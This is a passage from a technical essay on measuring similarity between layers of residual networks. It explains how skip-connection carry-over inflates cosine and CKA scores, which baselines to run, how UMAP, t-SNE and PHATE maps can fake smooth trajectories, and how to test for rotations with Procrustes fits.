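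Real writes may not spread evenly, and the baseline changes a great deal when they don't. Gahtan and colleagues derived the result for another case, where the state is a sum of writes that are uncorrelated with each other and have the same covariance, meaning they vary along the same directions in the same proportions. Linear CKA between layers i and j is then i/j, or 1/(1 + rho²) in terms of rho. This is the square of the cosine baseline, so a write as long as the state now gives 0.50. The isotropic formula gives the same answer when PR/d = 1, because states and writes then both spread evenly.

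| Random writes | Cosine | CKA if the writes spread evenly (PR/d = 0.02) | CKA if the writes spread like the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, rho = 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.998 | 0.92 |
| Ten, each with rho = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| One, rho = 1 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Both versions are special cases of one formula. If C_h is the covariance matrix of the states and C_w that of the writes, and the two are independent, then

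CKA = ‖C_h‖ / ‖C_h + C_w‖

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose all the writes vary along a single direction in which the states hardly vary at all. With 15 effective dimensions and rho = 1, CKA falls to 0.25. An analyst who knows only the sizes of the writes therefore can't say what linear CKA to expect from carry-over.

The assumption of many inputs also matters, because linear CKA is biased upward when there are too few. Gahtan and colleagues simulated layers with unrelated random states, using 10,000 inputs and a width of 1,024. Linear CKA between adjacent layers still averaged 0.093, although its large-sample value is 0. This matches the expected score for unrelated states that vary equally in all directions, which is about d/(n + d) for n inputs and width d. With 500 inputs, it would be 0.67. The bias is smaller for states with a few strong directions,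 because PR roughly replaces d in the formula. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise finds that the CKA expected from random pairings is largest for the layers with the largest effective dimension. With too few inputs, a change with depth in a heat map can therefore reflect only a change in effective dimension. A version of CKA corrected for sample size removes most of this bias.

### Sixteen language models against an accumulation baseline

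Gahtan and colleagues used their i/j result to correct a measure of depth for what the skip connection contributes. Let c(k) be the average linear CKA between layers k apart in a network with L layers. They define effective depth as

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) c(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. If the layers have nothing in common, D equals L, and if they are all identical in CKA's terms, D is 1. Substituting i/j gives 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. A 32-layer network with completely uncorrelated writes would therefore have an effective depth of 1.94. As Gahtan and colleagues stress, a low value doesn't mean that the network uses only a couple of its layers.

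In fifteen of sixteen language models, D fell below the accumulation value when computed from states averaged over the tokens of 10,000 passages. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was at 1.47 and OLMo-2-7B at 1.15. The layers of these fifteen models therefore agree more than this kind of carry-over would produce by itself. Gemma-3-12b was above the accumulation value, at 2.30. Scaling every token's state to unit length put all sixteen models below it, as did removing the first principal component.

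To find the source of the extra agreement, Gahtan and colleagues made the baseline more realistic. When they gave the uncorrelated writes their measured sizes, every model was still below the baseline, by 17 to 77%. When they also included the measured similarity between writes, every model was above the baseline, by 3 to 89%. They conclude that the extra agreement comes largely from writes that resemble one another. Direct measurements support this, since linear CKA between successive writes averaged 0.60 to 0.85 in the six models for which they report it.

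However, writes can be more varied than the i/j baseline assumes, contrary to their description of it. If each block wrote along its own set of directions, with no correlation between blocks, the covariance formula above would give a linear CKA of √(i/j), which is 0.71 instead of 0.50 for layers 10 and 20. Some of the gap could therefore come from blocks writing along different directions, and a baseline that represents each write by a single size can't separate this effect from correlation between blocks.

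Gahtan and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained copies. Training clearly changes how much the layers agree, but it can change it in either direction. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, effective depth falls from about 1.5 before training to about 1.1 after it, where uncorrelated writes would give 1.92. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rises from about 1.1 to about 1.5. The untrained values hardly varied across five random starts, so these differences are not due to chance in the initial weights. Gahtan and colleagues describe the trained and untrained networks as being in the same low range because D/L differed by at most 0.018, but dividing by the number of layers makes the differences look smaller than they are.

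In a further experiment they weakened the skip connections of a small 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. Multiplying the carried state by 0.75 at each addition left average linear CKA between adjacent layers at 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary network. Multiplying it by 0.5 reduced CKA to 0.84, and multiplying it by 0.25 reduced it to 0.52. We would expect this pattern if carry-over causes much of the agreement. But the networks with multipliers of 0.5 and 0.25 did no better than predicting characters from their overall frequencies, so we can't tell from this comparison how similar the layers of a working network would be without carry-over.

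### Cosine and CKA in a vision transformer

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, asked whether cosine similarity is good enough for comparing the layers of a transformer. They trained DeiT-S, an image model with 384-dimensional states, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They centred the classification token's states at each layer and compared every layer with the last. Average cosine similarity and linear CKA rose together with depth, as did accuracy when they applied the final classifier to earlier layers. Since a rotation lowers cosine similarity but leaves CKA unchanged, they infer that there is little or no rotation between layers, though this is disputed.

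The CKA and cosine curves would also rise together if the blocks added only noise to the residual stream. When the blocks' outputs are spread across directions in the same way as the states, baseline CKA is the square of baseline cosine, so the two must rise together. The parallel curves are evidence against a large rotation of the whole state, but not evidence that the layers share a learned computation.

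Jiang and colleagues also measured 1/rho, the length of the state divided by the length of the write, in the ImageNet model. They found high ratios and took them as a sign that the skip connections strongly shape the model's states. Under the cosine formula, a ratio of 3 gives a random-write cosine of 0.95, and a ratio of 5 gives 0.98.

Jiang and colleagues then trained nine-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of fully connected layers, to recognise MNIST handwritten digits. Without skip connections, linear CKA with the last layer followed neither the cosine similarity nor the accuracy of the final classifier. With skip connections, CKA and accuracy agreed. They conclude that skip connections remove the representations' freedom to rotate.

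That reading is reasonable, because the layers of a plain network don't share coordinates, so the final classifier has no reason to work on an earlier layer, however much that layer has extracted from the image. The result is weaker evidence about why the layers of the residual network agree. The skip connection carries each state forward, which also makes states more similar to the last one as fewer layers remain to add to them.

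### Does similarity have to rise as layers get closer?

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theorem. For any three layers in order, the cosine between the first and the third is lower than the cosine between the second and the third. They assume that training has led the network to move each state along the shortest path from its starting point to its end point. In the proof, this becomes a straight line:

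h(x) = (1 − x) h(0) + x h(1)

where x runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. The proof also gives both end points length 1. One printed derivative contains a slip, with (1 − x) in place of (1 − c), where c is the cosine between the end points. The conclusion survives the correction. The rate at which the cosine with the last state rises is

(1 − c²)(1 − x) / ‖h(x)‖³

which is positive all the way to the end unless the two end points lie on one line through the origin.

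This argument does not depend on what the blocks compute, so the theorem would also hold for points on a line between two random vectors. Similarly, when someone walks straight towards a tree, the angle between them and the tree, measured from a fixed point off that line, shrinks with every step.

Cosine similarity can rise steadily as layers get closer even if the states don't follow a straight line. In the ten-block example, the random writes turn the path at right angles at every step, but the cosine between states k blocks apart is 1.09^(−k/2), which still rises as k falls. A real computation can break this pattern. Suppose a block writes an intermediate result that a later block uses and then erases, so that the states are (10, 0), (10, 5) and (10, 0). The first and third states have a cosine of 1, while the second and third have a cosine of only 0.89, even though they are closer together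 in the network.

An analyst can check the straight-line assumption by dividing the distance between the first and last states by the total length of the steps between them. The ratio is 1 for a straight line and about 0.18 for 31 equal steps at right angles to one another. Gahtan and colleagues found that, in their models, this ratio correlated only moderately (0.65) with their measure of how much the layers differ.

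Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not follow the assumption exactly. A few of their images had a negative cosine between early layers and the last one. The cosine is negative only when rho cos phi is below −1, which means the writes more than cancelled the early state along its own direction. Random writes would almost never do that, so these few images are better evidence of an active change than the many that follow the theorem.

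The heat maps from Jiang and colleagues are less conclusive. On CIFAR-10, the later layers formed a plateau of high similarity, which they take as a hint that some of them are redundant. On ImageNet, similarity fell quickly as layers got further apart. Writes of constant length also produce a plateau in the later layers, so the CIFAR-10 pattern can't count as evidence of redundancy until it is compared with measured write sizes.

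### Which baselines to run

The formulas are useful for a quick check, but a safer baseline uses the recorded activations, with the same inputs, preparation and score as the real comparison. This baseline accounts for small samples and uneven variance.

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Random writes of matched size | The states and the length of each write | The direction of the writes and everything that depends on it |
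| Writes shuffled across inputs | The states and the full set of real writes, including their average and spread | The link between an input and its own write |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the recording sites | The learned weights, and with them the sizes of the writes |

**Random writes** give the carry-over baseline in its strict sense. For each input, the analyst draws a new random direction, scales it to the length of the real write and adds it to the recorded state. The direction must differ between inputs because centring would remove a shared one. This baseline suits cosine similarity, which depends only on the size and angle of the write. It is often too high for linear CKA because real writes rarely spread evenly over all directions.

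**Shuffled writes** are the better choice for linear CKA. The analyst adds to each state the write that the block produced for a different input. In large samples, the resulting CKA matches the value from the covariance formula with the measured C_w, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how the writes spread. If measured CKA is clearly higher than this baseline, each input's write tends to repeat or strengthen the arrangement that the state already had; if it is lower, the writes counteract that arrangement. Shuffling breaks any relation between the lengths of a state and its write, so the analyst should either leave out the first token and rescale the states beforehand, or give each borrowed write the length of the one it replaces.

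When a comparison spans several layers, we can shuffle either the sum of the blocks' writes or each block's writes separately. Only shuffling the sum preserves any reinforcement or cancellation between blocks. If the two baselines differ, the blocks' writes depend on one another.

The usual way to test a similarity score is to shuffle the states rather than the writes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calibrates linear CKA and other scores by randomly reordering the inputs on one side of the comparison, so that each state is paired with the state of a different input. This works for two separate models, where any agreement beyond chance is of interest. Between two layers of one residual network, it also removes the agreement carried over by the skip connection, so almost any pair of nearby layers will beat the baseline.

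The procedure takes little compute because reordering the inputs only relabels an existing table of dot products. The paper reports that computing linear CKA for 200 reorderings took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card. The same shortcut works for shuffled writes if the analyst also stores the dot products between every state and every write.

**An untrained network** shows how much agreement the architecture and its starting weights produce before any learning. It is a poor measure of carry-over in the trained network because its writes differ in size from the trained network's. In the GPT-2 comparison by Pandey and colleagues, for example, adjacent layers were closer in the untrained copy than in the trained one. An untrained network's writes also depend on the input. A block with random weights gives similar writes to similar states, so some of the network's CKA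 comes from the writes themselves. Several random starts are worth running. Reporting rho for both the trained and the untrained network lets the reader see how much of the difference between them comes from write size.

Shuffling writes within groups of inputs can narrow down what the writes add. Suppose that linear CKA between layers 10 and 11 is 0.95 for the 500 nouns, 0.98 with random writes of matched size, and 0.80 with the real writes shuffled across all the nouns. The real writes vary in far fewer directions than random ones, and with the real writes, carry-over would account for a CKA of only 0.80. The random-write figure alone would have made the agreement look unremarkable. The analyst then exchanges writes only between animals or only between vehicles, and gets 0.94. Most of the agreement above 0.80 therefore comes from what the block writes for a whole category, and very little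 depends on the particular noun.

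## Building a joint embedding of several layers

A map of several layers can show groups of inputs forming and the path each input takes through the network. It can also make carry-over look like a meaningful result, because a state copied from layer to layer appears as a smooth line. How much this matters depends on the mapping method and on which layers the analyst fits the map to. The analyst can fit a separate map to each layer, fit separate maps and then align them, fit one map to all the layers, or fit a map to one layer and apply it to the rest.

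### Separate maps and aligned maps

*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) studies small transformers that learn the rules of cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to the cells around them. For one two-block model, it draws a separate map at each of five points along the residual stream. Each map shows 6,400 states, reduced from 128 dimensions to 50 with PCA and then to two with t-SNE. Like UMAP, t-SNE is a non-linear method designed to keep near neighbours together. The paper presents the maps as qualitative, and they were drawn with one random seed.

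Separate maps can show whether a group exists at a given layer. If the same group appears on two neighbouring maps, the later layer may hold only a copy of it. If the group appears only on the later map, the block between them has probably changed which states are close together, provided a second run of t-SNE gives the same result.

Positions on separate maps aren't comparable, even with PCA. Suppose the states at layer 10 have a variance of 10.0 along direction A and 9.9 along direction B, and at layer 11 the two variances are swapped. PCA puts the direction with the larger variance on the horizontal axis, so the second map is a mirror image of the first even though the states have hardly changed.

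An orthogonal Procrustes fit, which finds the best rotation or reflection, would undo that flip. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier method by Coifman and Hirn that aligns separately built maps of changing data. If two maps agree after alignment, the layers arrange the inputs similarly along the directions shown. This agreement can't show whether one layer copies the other's representation or expresses it in a different basis, because the alignment removes any rotation.

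Aligned maps can also disagree when the activations have barely changed between layers. Suppose the variances along directions A, B and C are 10, 5.1 and 5.0 at one layer and 10, 5.0 and 5.1 at the next. The first map plots A against B, and the second plots A against C. If B and C separate the inputs differently, no rotation will make the maps match. Aligning the states in the full space, before reducing their dimension, avoids this problem.

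### One map for all the layers

The states at all layers of a residual network share the same coordinates, so an analyst can stack them and fit one map to them all. With PCA, this gives every layer the same axes. PCA can only shrink distances, so two dots far apart represent states at least as far apart. Two dots in the same place may represent states that differ greatly along directions the map leaves out. If states from different layers really are close, the skip connection may be the reason. With UMAP and t-SNE, even distant dots may not represent distant states.

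Differences between layers can dominate the main axes of a joint embedding. If the mean states of 33 layers lie one unit apart along a line, their variance along it is about 91. A distinction between nouns with a variance of 20 at every layer would come second, and the map would mostly show layer number. Subtracting each layer's own mean makes the arrangement of the inputs easier to see, while subtracting a single overall mean keeps the movement of the average state visible.

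A smooth curve on a joint PCA map is weak evidence of organised computation. If all the writes in a 32-block network have the same length and are at right angles to one another, PCA on the 33 states of one input puts 61% of the variance on the first axis and 15% on the second, and the points lie exactly on a parabola. The path looks like a single sweeping movement even though the writes have no direction in common. The average path of many inputs would look the same if the average writes had these properties.

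### A map fitted to layer 0

Pandey and colleagues fitted PCA with 50 components to the layer-0 states of all 150 prompts, then fitted UMAP to the reduced states. They applied both fitted transformations unchanged to every later layer. They argue that the fixed coordinates make the paths reflect actual distances in the original space.

However, a map fitted only to layer 0 can't show directions that later blocks write if layer 0 doesn't vary along them. Let the columns of V be the directions that PCA finds at layer 0, each of unit length, and let μ be the mean state there. If S is the sum of the writes up to layer m, the map places the later state at

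Vᵀ(h_m − μ) = Vᵀ(h_0 − μ) + VᵀS

The first term is the original position, which the skip connection carries forward in full. The second contains only the part of the writes that lies along the old directions. For example, suppose the layer-0 states of some nouns vary only in their first two coordinates. A block then writes (0, 0, 5) for living things and (0, 0, −5) for the other nouns. The two groups are now completely separated along the third coordinate, but their dots stay in the same places on the map.

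The loss is large in practice, so the map exaggerates how much stays the same from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Small, 50 components would capture on average 6.5% of the squared length of a random write, so the write would appear about a quarter of its real length. In TinyLlama, another of the three models, the share would be 2.4%.

If the dots stay in place, the writes have not changed the old content along its original directions, but they may have added any amount of new content in other directions. If the dots move, some writes lie along the old directions. Reporting the share of each layer's variance that the map captures would show at which layer the map stops being useful. The analyst can also fit the map to the last layer and apply it to the earlier ones, to see at what depth the directions with the most variance in the last layer start to carry information.

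UMAP has a further problem here, because it places a new state according to its nearest neighbours among the states used for fitting. If the later states have all moved far in the same direction, they may share the same few layer-0 states as nearest neighbours, and UMAP would then place them close together. This effect could contribute to a pattern in the maps by Pandey and colleagues, where prompts about animals converge into a compact region in the final layers. Their numerical results don't depend on the map because they were computed in the full space.

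Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new states, so it can't provide a fixed map at all.

### How carry-over enters a neighbour graph

UMAP links each state to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours among all the states in the data, giving nearer ones more weight. In a joint map, each token has one state per layer, and carry-over through the skip connection makes these states similar. A token's states from other layers can therefore fill its list of neighbours and leave no room for other tokens.

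Suppose that the centred states of all tokens at one layer have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The squared distance between any two of them is then 2. Let each later block add a random write with rho = 0.3, at right angles to everything before it. As in the carry-over baseline, each write multiplies the squared length of the state by 1.09 and leaves its dot product with the starting state at 1. The squared distance between a token's state and its own state k blocks later is therefore

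1 + (1.09)^k − 2 = (1.09)^k − 1

This stays below 2 until (1.09)^k reaches 3, at k = 12.7, so for about twelve layers a token's own later state is nearer than any other token at the starting layer. Earlier states have no such limit, because the squared distance to the token's own state j blocks earlier is 1 − (1.09)^(−j), which is always less than 1.

UMAP uses 15 neighbours by default. In a 32-block network of this kind, from layer 4 onwards, all 15 nearest neighbours of a token's state are that token's own states at other layers, even when other tokens' states from all layers are candidates. Only the first few layers contain any links between tokens, so UMAP almost inevitably draws each token as a separate smooth thread. The threads look like orderly trajectories, although the writes were random rather than learned.

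The number of layers for which a token's own later state remains nearer than another token's state depends on the write size and on how similar the tokens are. It is 28 with rho = 0.2 and only four with rho = 0.5. With rho = 0.3 and the other token at a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0, it is three. With cosine distance, the limit in the right-angle example disappears, because the cosine between copies of one token is always positive and the cosine between different tokens is 0.

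The map can also show the opposite pattern, with one island per layer. This happens if the mean state moves by more than about 1.4 from one layer to the next, because a token's state is then closer to other tokens at the same layer than to its own next state. This shared shift may or may not matter to the computation, but subtracting each layer's mean would turn the islands back into threads.

A larger neighbourhood helps because the same token's states at other layers can't fill it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) set UMAP to 300 neighbours to map the final-layer states of a 36-layer Qwen3 model doing addition. In a joint map with the same setting, at least 260 of each state's links would have to go to other tokens, though the links to the same token at other layers would still tend to be the heaviest. In t-SNE, perplexity acts as an effective number of neighbours, so t-SNE has the same weakness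 when perplexity is small compared with the number of layers.

PHATE, a method designed to preserve paths and branches, also starts from neighbours. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between two states as having weight exp(−(E/ε)^α), where E is the distance between them, ε is the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour, and α sets how sharply the weight falls. Because ε can differ between the two states, PHATE calculates the weight from each end and averages the two values. It then turns the weights into probabilities for a random walk between states, runs the walk for several steps, and compares where walks from different starting points are likely to end up. It places the dots to match those differences.

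In the random-write example with k = 5, the five nearest neighbours of a state in the middle of the network are all states of the same token, from at most three layers away. This makes ε about 0.48, so another token at the same layer is about 3ε away. With α = 4, the link to that other token has a weight of roughly exp(−81), compared with exp(−1) for the link to the fifth neighbour. The random walk therefore stays almost entirely on the token's own thread, and more steps mostly move it along that thread.

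Horoi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that PHATE kept trajectories connected where UMAP and t-SNE tended to break them up. They tested the methods on the weights of image networks during retraining and on an artificial tree whose branches were known to be connected. PHATE is therefore a good choice for displaying a path, and a break in a path on a UMAP map may come from the method rather than from a sudden change in the network. But an unbroken path is weak evidence about what the blocks compute, because the skip connection already keeps successive states close when each block adds only a small update.

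### Continuity by construction in multislice PHATE

Gigante and colleagues built a version of PHATE, called multislice PHATE, to follow a network through training. Each dot is a hidden unit after a given training epoch (one pass through the training data), and the unit's responses to a fixed set of inputs describe it. A slice is the set of all units at one epoch. Their method allows only two kinds of link:

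- different units can be linked if they are in the same slice;
- a unit can be linked to itself in other slices.

Every other link has a weight of zero, so a unit at epoch 10 can't be linked directly to a different unit at epoch 11, however similar their responses are.

They tested multislice PHATE on a network with three layers of 64 units, trained for 300 epochs to recognise handwritten digits. For each unit at each epoch, they compared its ten nearest neighbours on the map with its ten nearest in the original data, counting only units from the same epoch. The average overlap was 26% for multislice PHATE and 5% for standard PHATE. Standard t-SNE and Isomap, another neighbour-graph method, scored 6%. With 192 units, two random lists of ten would overlap by about 5%, so the three standard methods had lost almost all the information about which units were alike at a given epoch. The likely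 reason is that many of each unit's links went to its own copies from the other 299 epochs. This would be an example, in real data, of the problem that a joint map of layers has.

The restriction on links therefore has a purpose, but it makes continuity a poor guide to how much a unit has changed. The link between two copies of a unit has weight exp(−E²/ε²), where E is the distance between the copies and ε is the average distance from a unit to one of its own near neighbours in time. If every unit changed ten times as much between epochs, E and ε would both be ten times as large and the weights would stay the same. A sudden jump by one unit is more informative, because that unit has changed more than is usual in this network.

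Standard t-SNE preserved each unit's neighbours in time slightly better than multislice PHATE (96% against 95%), without any special links, so the continuity was also in the data. Multislice PHATE did better on an outside check, with a correlation of 0.81 between the rate at which units moved on its map and the rate at which the network's validation loss changed, compared with −0.04 for standard t-SNE.

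Xie and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks, linking each unit to itself across both training epochs and time steps. An analyst could apply it to depth by linking each token to itself across layers. The skip connections and these links would both make a token's path through the map smoother, so a smooth path would not be evidence that the layers preserve a computation. The map could still show which tokens group together at each layer.

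### Trajectories in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the last token's state before the attention component and before the MLP in each of the 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 states of 4,096 numbers for each text. They trained one autoencoder on all of these states, a network that learned to compress each state to two numbers and reconstruct the original from them. Each state counted as a separate example, so the training didn't explicitly reward the autoencoder for placing states from successive layers near each other.

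On the average path over 1,000 test texts, the gaps between points widen with depth. This matches the full-space measurements, in which the steps got somewhat longer, especially in the last third of the network. The autoencoder also reconstructed later states better than early ones, but this is harder to interpret because its squared-error training gives the longer states of later layers more influence.

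They also fitted PCA to all the layers together, after subtracting one overall mean. Individual texts followed much the same path as the average. This indicates that the path mostly shows how the part of the states that texts share changes with depth, and much less what the model does with a particular text. The shape of the path doesn't show that the computation is organised, since random writes can also produce a smooth curve.

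A separate analysis of single coordinates plotted each coordinate's value against its slope from layer to layer. The points made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero with the layers in shuffled order. But any value that repeatedly rises and falls will tend to trace loops in one direction, because the point moves right when the slope is positive and left when it is negative. Shuffling destroys this relation, so random writes would probably also produce more turns than the shuffled control.

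In the most interesting test, Fernando and Guitchounts chose a grid of points on the PCA map, typically ten by ten, converted each point back into a full state, and substituted it for the original state at one of several layers. They then followed the path over the next twelve recorded states. If the skip connection carried the new state forward and the writes stayed the same, the displacement would keep its size. A return toward the original path is therefore evidence that the writes changed and cancelled some of the displacement.

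The evidence for a return is mixed, however. The full paper reports the strongest recovery after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, while changes at layer 0 often led far from the usual path. A later short version of *Transformer Dynamics* reports a pull towards the original states after changes at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and calls the result preliminary. The two sets of results match only for layer 7. The test also used a single prompt, and the replacement states were unusual. Each was rebuilt from two map coordinates, with average values along the other 4,094 directions, so the procedure not only moved the state on the map but also removed most of what was specific to the prompt.

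### Maps of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B

Ning and colleagues made joint maps from passages of old books, using 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 for LLaMa-7B. They name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but number its blocks from 0 to 11, which matches GPT-2 Small. They scaled the states from all layers to unit length and fitted PCA to them. They then projected only averages over passages or over positions, because a dot for every state would have made the maps unreadable.

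The PCA maps show a clear progression from layer to layer in both models. Averaging removes much of the variation between tokens and leaves the differences between layers, so we would expect some progression whenever the average state changes only slightly from one layer to the next. The maps show how the average state changes, but not whether later layers use the states in the same way.

Ning and colleagues' UMAP maps are better evidence of what the blocks do, because they show the writes instead of the states. The team fitted UMAP with cosine distance to 100,000 writes from the middle blocks and then mapped a different set of 500,000. Attention and MLP writes separated in every run. A write doesn't contain a copy of the earlier state, so direct carry-over can't explain the separation.

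The repeated runs were less stable in other respects. Some of the LLaMa maps had a few extreme outliers, which squeezed all the other dots into a small area. When Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 500,000 writes instead of 100,000, this happened nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't fix it. They traced some outliers to particular punctuation and formatting tokens. UMAP put two of these outliers, from different passages, almost on top of each other, which made the writes look nearly identical even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.08.

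### Checking a map

Any claim based on a map should also hold in the full space. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that UMAP doesn't preserve global structure and tends to make data look evenly dense. The paper therefore relies on large-scale patterns that depend on which points are close both on the map and in the original space. An analyst can measure how well the map preserves neighbours with the neighbour overlap that Gigante and colleagues used. The analyst should report the overlap within layers separately from the overlap between copies of the same token, because a map may preserve the second but not the first, and should compare both with the overlap expected by chance.

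Joint maps can also be used only as illustrations. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane et al., 2026) studies models that reason through six successive internal states instead of written words. The states from all steps were stacked to make joint maps, but step sizes and changes of direction were calculated from the original states. Carry-over can matter even here, although the steps are not layers. One of the models, COCONUT, uses its last state at one step as the input to the next, so the skip connections can carry a copy of it forward.

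Differences between layers should be larger than differences between runs of the mapping method. With separate maps, the analyst can map layer 10 twice with different random seeds, align the two maps, and measure the average distance between matching points. If that distance is 1.1 between the two maps of layer 10 and 0.8 between the maps of layers 10 and 11, the maps provide no evidence that block 10 changed anything. With a joint map, the movement from one layer to the next should be similar across runs after alignment. PCA gives essentially the same map with every seed, so the analyst should vary the sample of inputs instead.

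Mapping the writes alongside the states helps show where a group comes from. If animals and vehicles form separate groups in the states at layer 20 but not in the writes of the preceding blocks, the skip connection may have carried the grouping from much earlier. If the writes are grouped too, the blocks are at least adding to the grouping, though perhaps only because their inputs were already grouped.

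The analyst can also forbid links between copies of the same token, which is the reverse of what multislice PHATE does. The neighbour search then considers only other tokens, so successive states of one token end up together only if they have neighbours in common. In the random-write example, this removes the threads. In real data, some carry-over remains, because the skip connection tends to keep tokens that are close at layer 5 close at layer 6.

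A surrogate built from random or shuffled writes accounts for this remaining effect. The analyst starts from each token's real layer-0 state and adds each write to the surrogate's own previous state, so the changes accumulate as they do in the network.

The surrogate needs its own map, made with the same method and settings and shown beside the real one. A PCA map fitted to the real data would hide most of the surrogate's random writes, just as a layer-0 map hides directions that first appear in later layers. Fitting UMAP to both sets together would link the real and surrogate versions of each token, because both start from the same state.

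Suppose a joint UMAP map of the 500 nouns shows 500 smooth threads, and the animal threads come together around layer 12. The surrogate maps also have smooth threads, with the same share of links between copies of one token, but their animal threads never come together. Carry-over would then explain the smooth threads but not why the animal threads come together. If the animals also move closer together in the full space, relative to the other nouns, the change is worth investigating.

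## Testing whether the basis changes between layers

Two layers can hold the same content along different directions. A residual block only adds to the state, but it can rotate the content by adding a suitable vector to each state. Cosine similarity does not distinguish such a rotation from noise, but an orthogonal Procrustes fit can if the analyst uses enough tokens and scores the fit on held-out tokens.

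### How adding can rotate

Suppose states have two coordinates and a block writes (−0.3y, 0.3x) when it receives (x, y). Adding the write to the state turns (10, 0) into (10, 3) and (0, 10) into (−3, 10). Both states rotate anticlockwise by 16.7 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.3, and become 4% longer. The matrix A that produces this write is antisymmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. An antisymmetric matrix always produces a write at right angles to the state. In 768 dimensions, such a write can rotate the state in 384 separate planes at once.

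The cosine between each state and its successor is 0.958, the same as a random write 0.3 times as long as the state would give. But the antisymmetric map moves every state by the same rule, while random writes turn some states clockwise and others anticlockwise. A single rotation fitted to all the states can therefore undo the antisymmetric map's writes but not the random ones.

The two kinds of write can have very different effects over several blocks. Ten turns of 16.7 degrees in one plane add up to 167 degrees, which brings the cosine between the first and last states to −0.97, compared with 0.65 after ten random writes. A network with small writes can therefore rotate the whole state by a large angle if it spreads the rotation over many blocks.

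The turns add up like this only if the blocks share a plane. If each block turns the state in a new direction, the cosine after ten blocks is 0.65 again. Fernando and Guitchounts's *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gives some evidence on this by writing each block's local effect as the identity plus a remainder. The strongest directions of adjacent blocks were largely unrelated, except in the middle layers of a trained OLMo model, where their alignment reached 3.8 times the baseline. Turns coordinated across many blocks therefore seem uncommon, although strong directions are not quite the same as planes of rotation.

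### Fitting and scoring a rotation

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) sets out the Procrustes procedure, which it uses to align a model's states for other languages with its states for English. The same steps work for two layers:

1. Stack the states of the same n tokens as the rows of X (earlier layer) and Y (later layer), and subtract each layer's mean.
2. Compute the cross-covariance XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ holds non-negative numbers called singular values.
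3. Take R = UVᵀ. No other rotation or reflection brings XR closer to Y in squared distance.
4. To allow for growth in length, multiply by c, the sum of the singular values divided by ‖X‖².

The usual measure of fit is R² = 1 − ‖cXR − Y‖²/‖Y‖², the share of the later layer's variance that the rotated earlier layer explains. The analyst should fit R and c on one set of passages and compute R² on another. Splitting by passage is safer than splitting by token, because tokens from one passage share much of their context.

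*DuoJEPA* (2026), which translates between two separately trained embedding spaces, compares a scaled rotation with an unconstrained linear map and with a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs, scoring all three on held-out data. Between layers of one residual network, shuffling the pairs would lose what the residual connection carries over from the earlier state, so the better comparisons are the identity map, which leaves the earlier state unchanged, and the same fit after shuffling only the writes across inputs.

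With many tokens, three kinds of write that are all 0.3 times as long as the state would give these values of R²:

| Write | Identity map | Best scaled rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric map of the state | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Random direction for each input | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One fixed random matrix applied to every state | 0.92 | 0.96 |

A random write that is independent of the state adds nothing systematic to the cross-covariance, which is then just the covariance of the earlier states. U and V are equal, so the best rotation is the identity. If the write instead applies a fixed random matrix to the state, that matrix is half symmetric and half antisymmetric, and the antisymmetric half rotates the states, so even a block with untrained weights can produce a consistent rotation. A rotation that fits better than the identity therefore shows that the writes depend on the states in a regular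 way, but not that the network has learned to move content.

### How the fit can mislead

A handful of points in a space with many more dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. If they also have similar lengths, some rotation will carry them almost exactly onto any other set of the same kind. For two unrelated sets of n states that vary equally in all d directions, with n no larger than d, random-matrix theory gives an expected R² on the fitted tokens of about

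(1 − n/4d)²

A scaled rotation fitted to 500 nouns in 768 dimensions would have an R² of 0.70 by chance. On new nouns, the same scaled rotation would have an R² of about −0.70, which is worse than always predicting the mean. With ten times as many tokens as dimensions, the chance R² falls to about 0.07.

In a residual network, this error can look convincing. If a block adds noise 0.3 times as long as the state, the identity map explains 92% of the later variance. With only 50 tokens, the best rotation would explain more than 99%, so the block would appear to rotate the content. Since 50 centred tokens span only 49 directions, the data do not determine what the rotation does along the other 719.

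These undetermined directions also distort the apparent size of the rotation. The usual measure of size is ‖R − I‖, the distance between the rotation matrix R and the identity matrix I. For a completely random rotation, it is about √(2d), or 39 in 768 dimensions. In *An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth*, Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) split each layer transition in six instruction-tuned models into a rotation and a remainder. The size of the rotation was nearly constant across depth, while the remainder peaked at the last transition. They present these results as descriptions, not as measures of computation. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports that they also caution that their rotation sizes may be at the value for a random rotation. If so, we would expect the sizes to be nearly constant.

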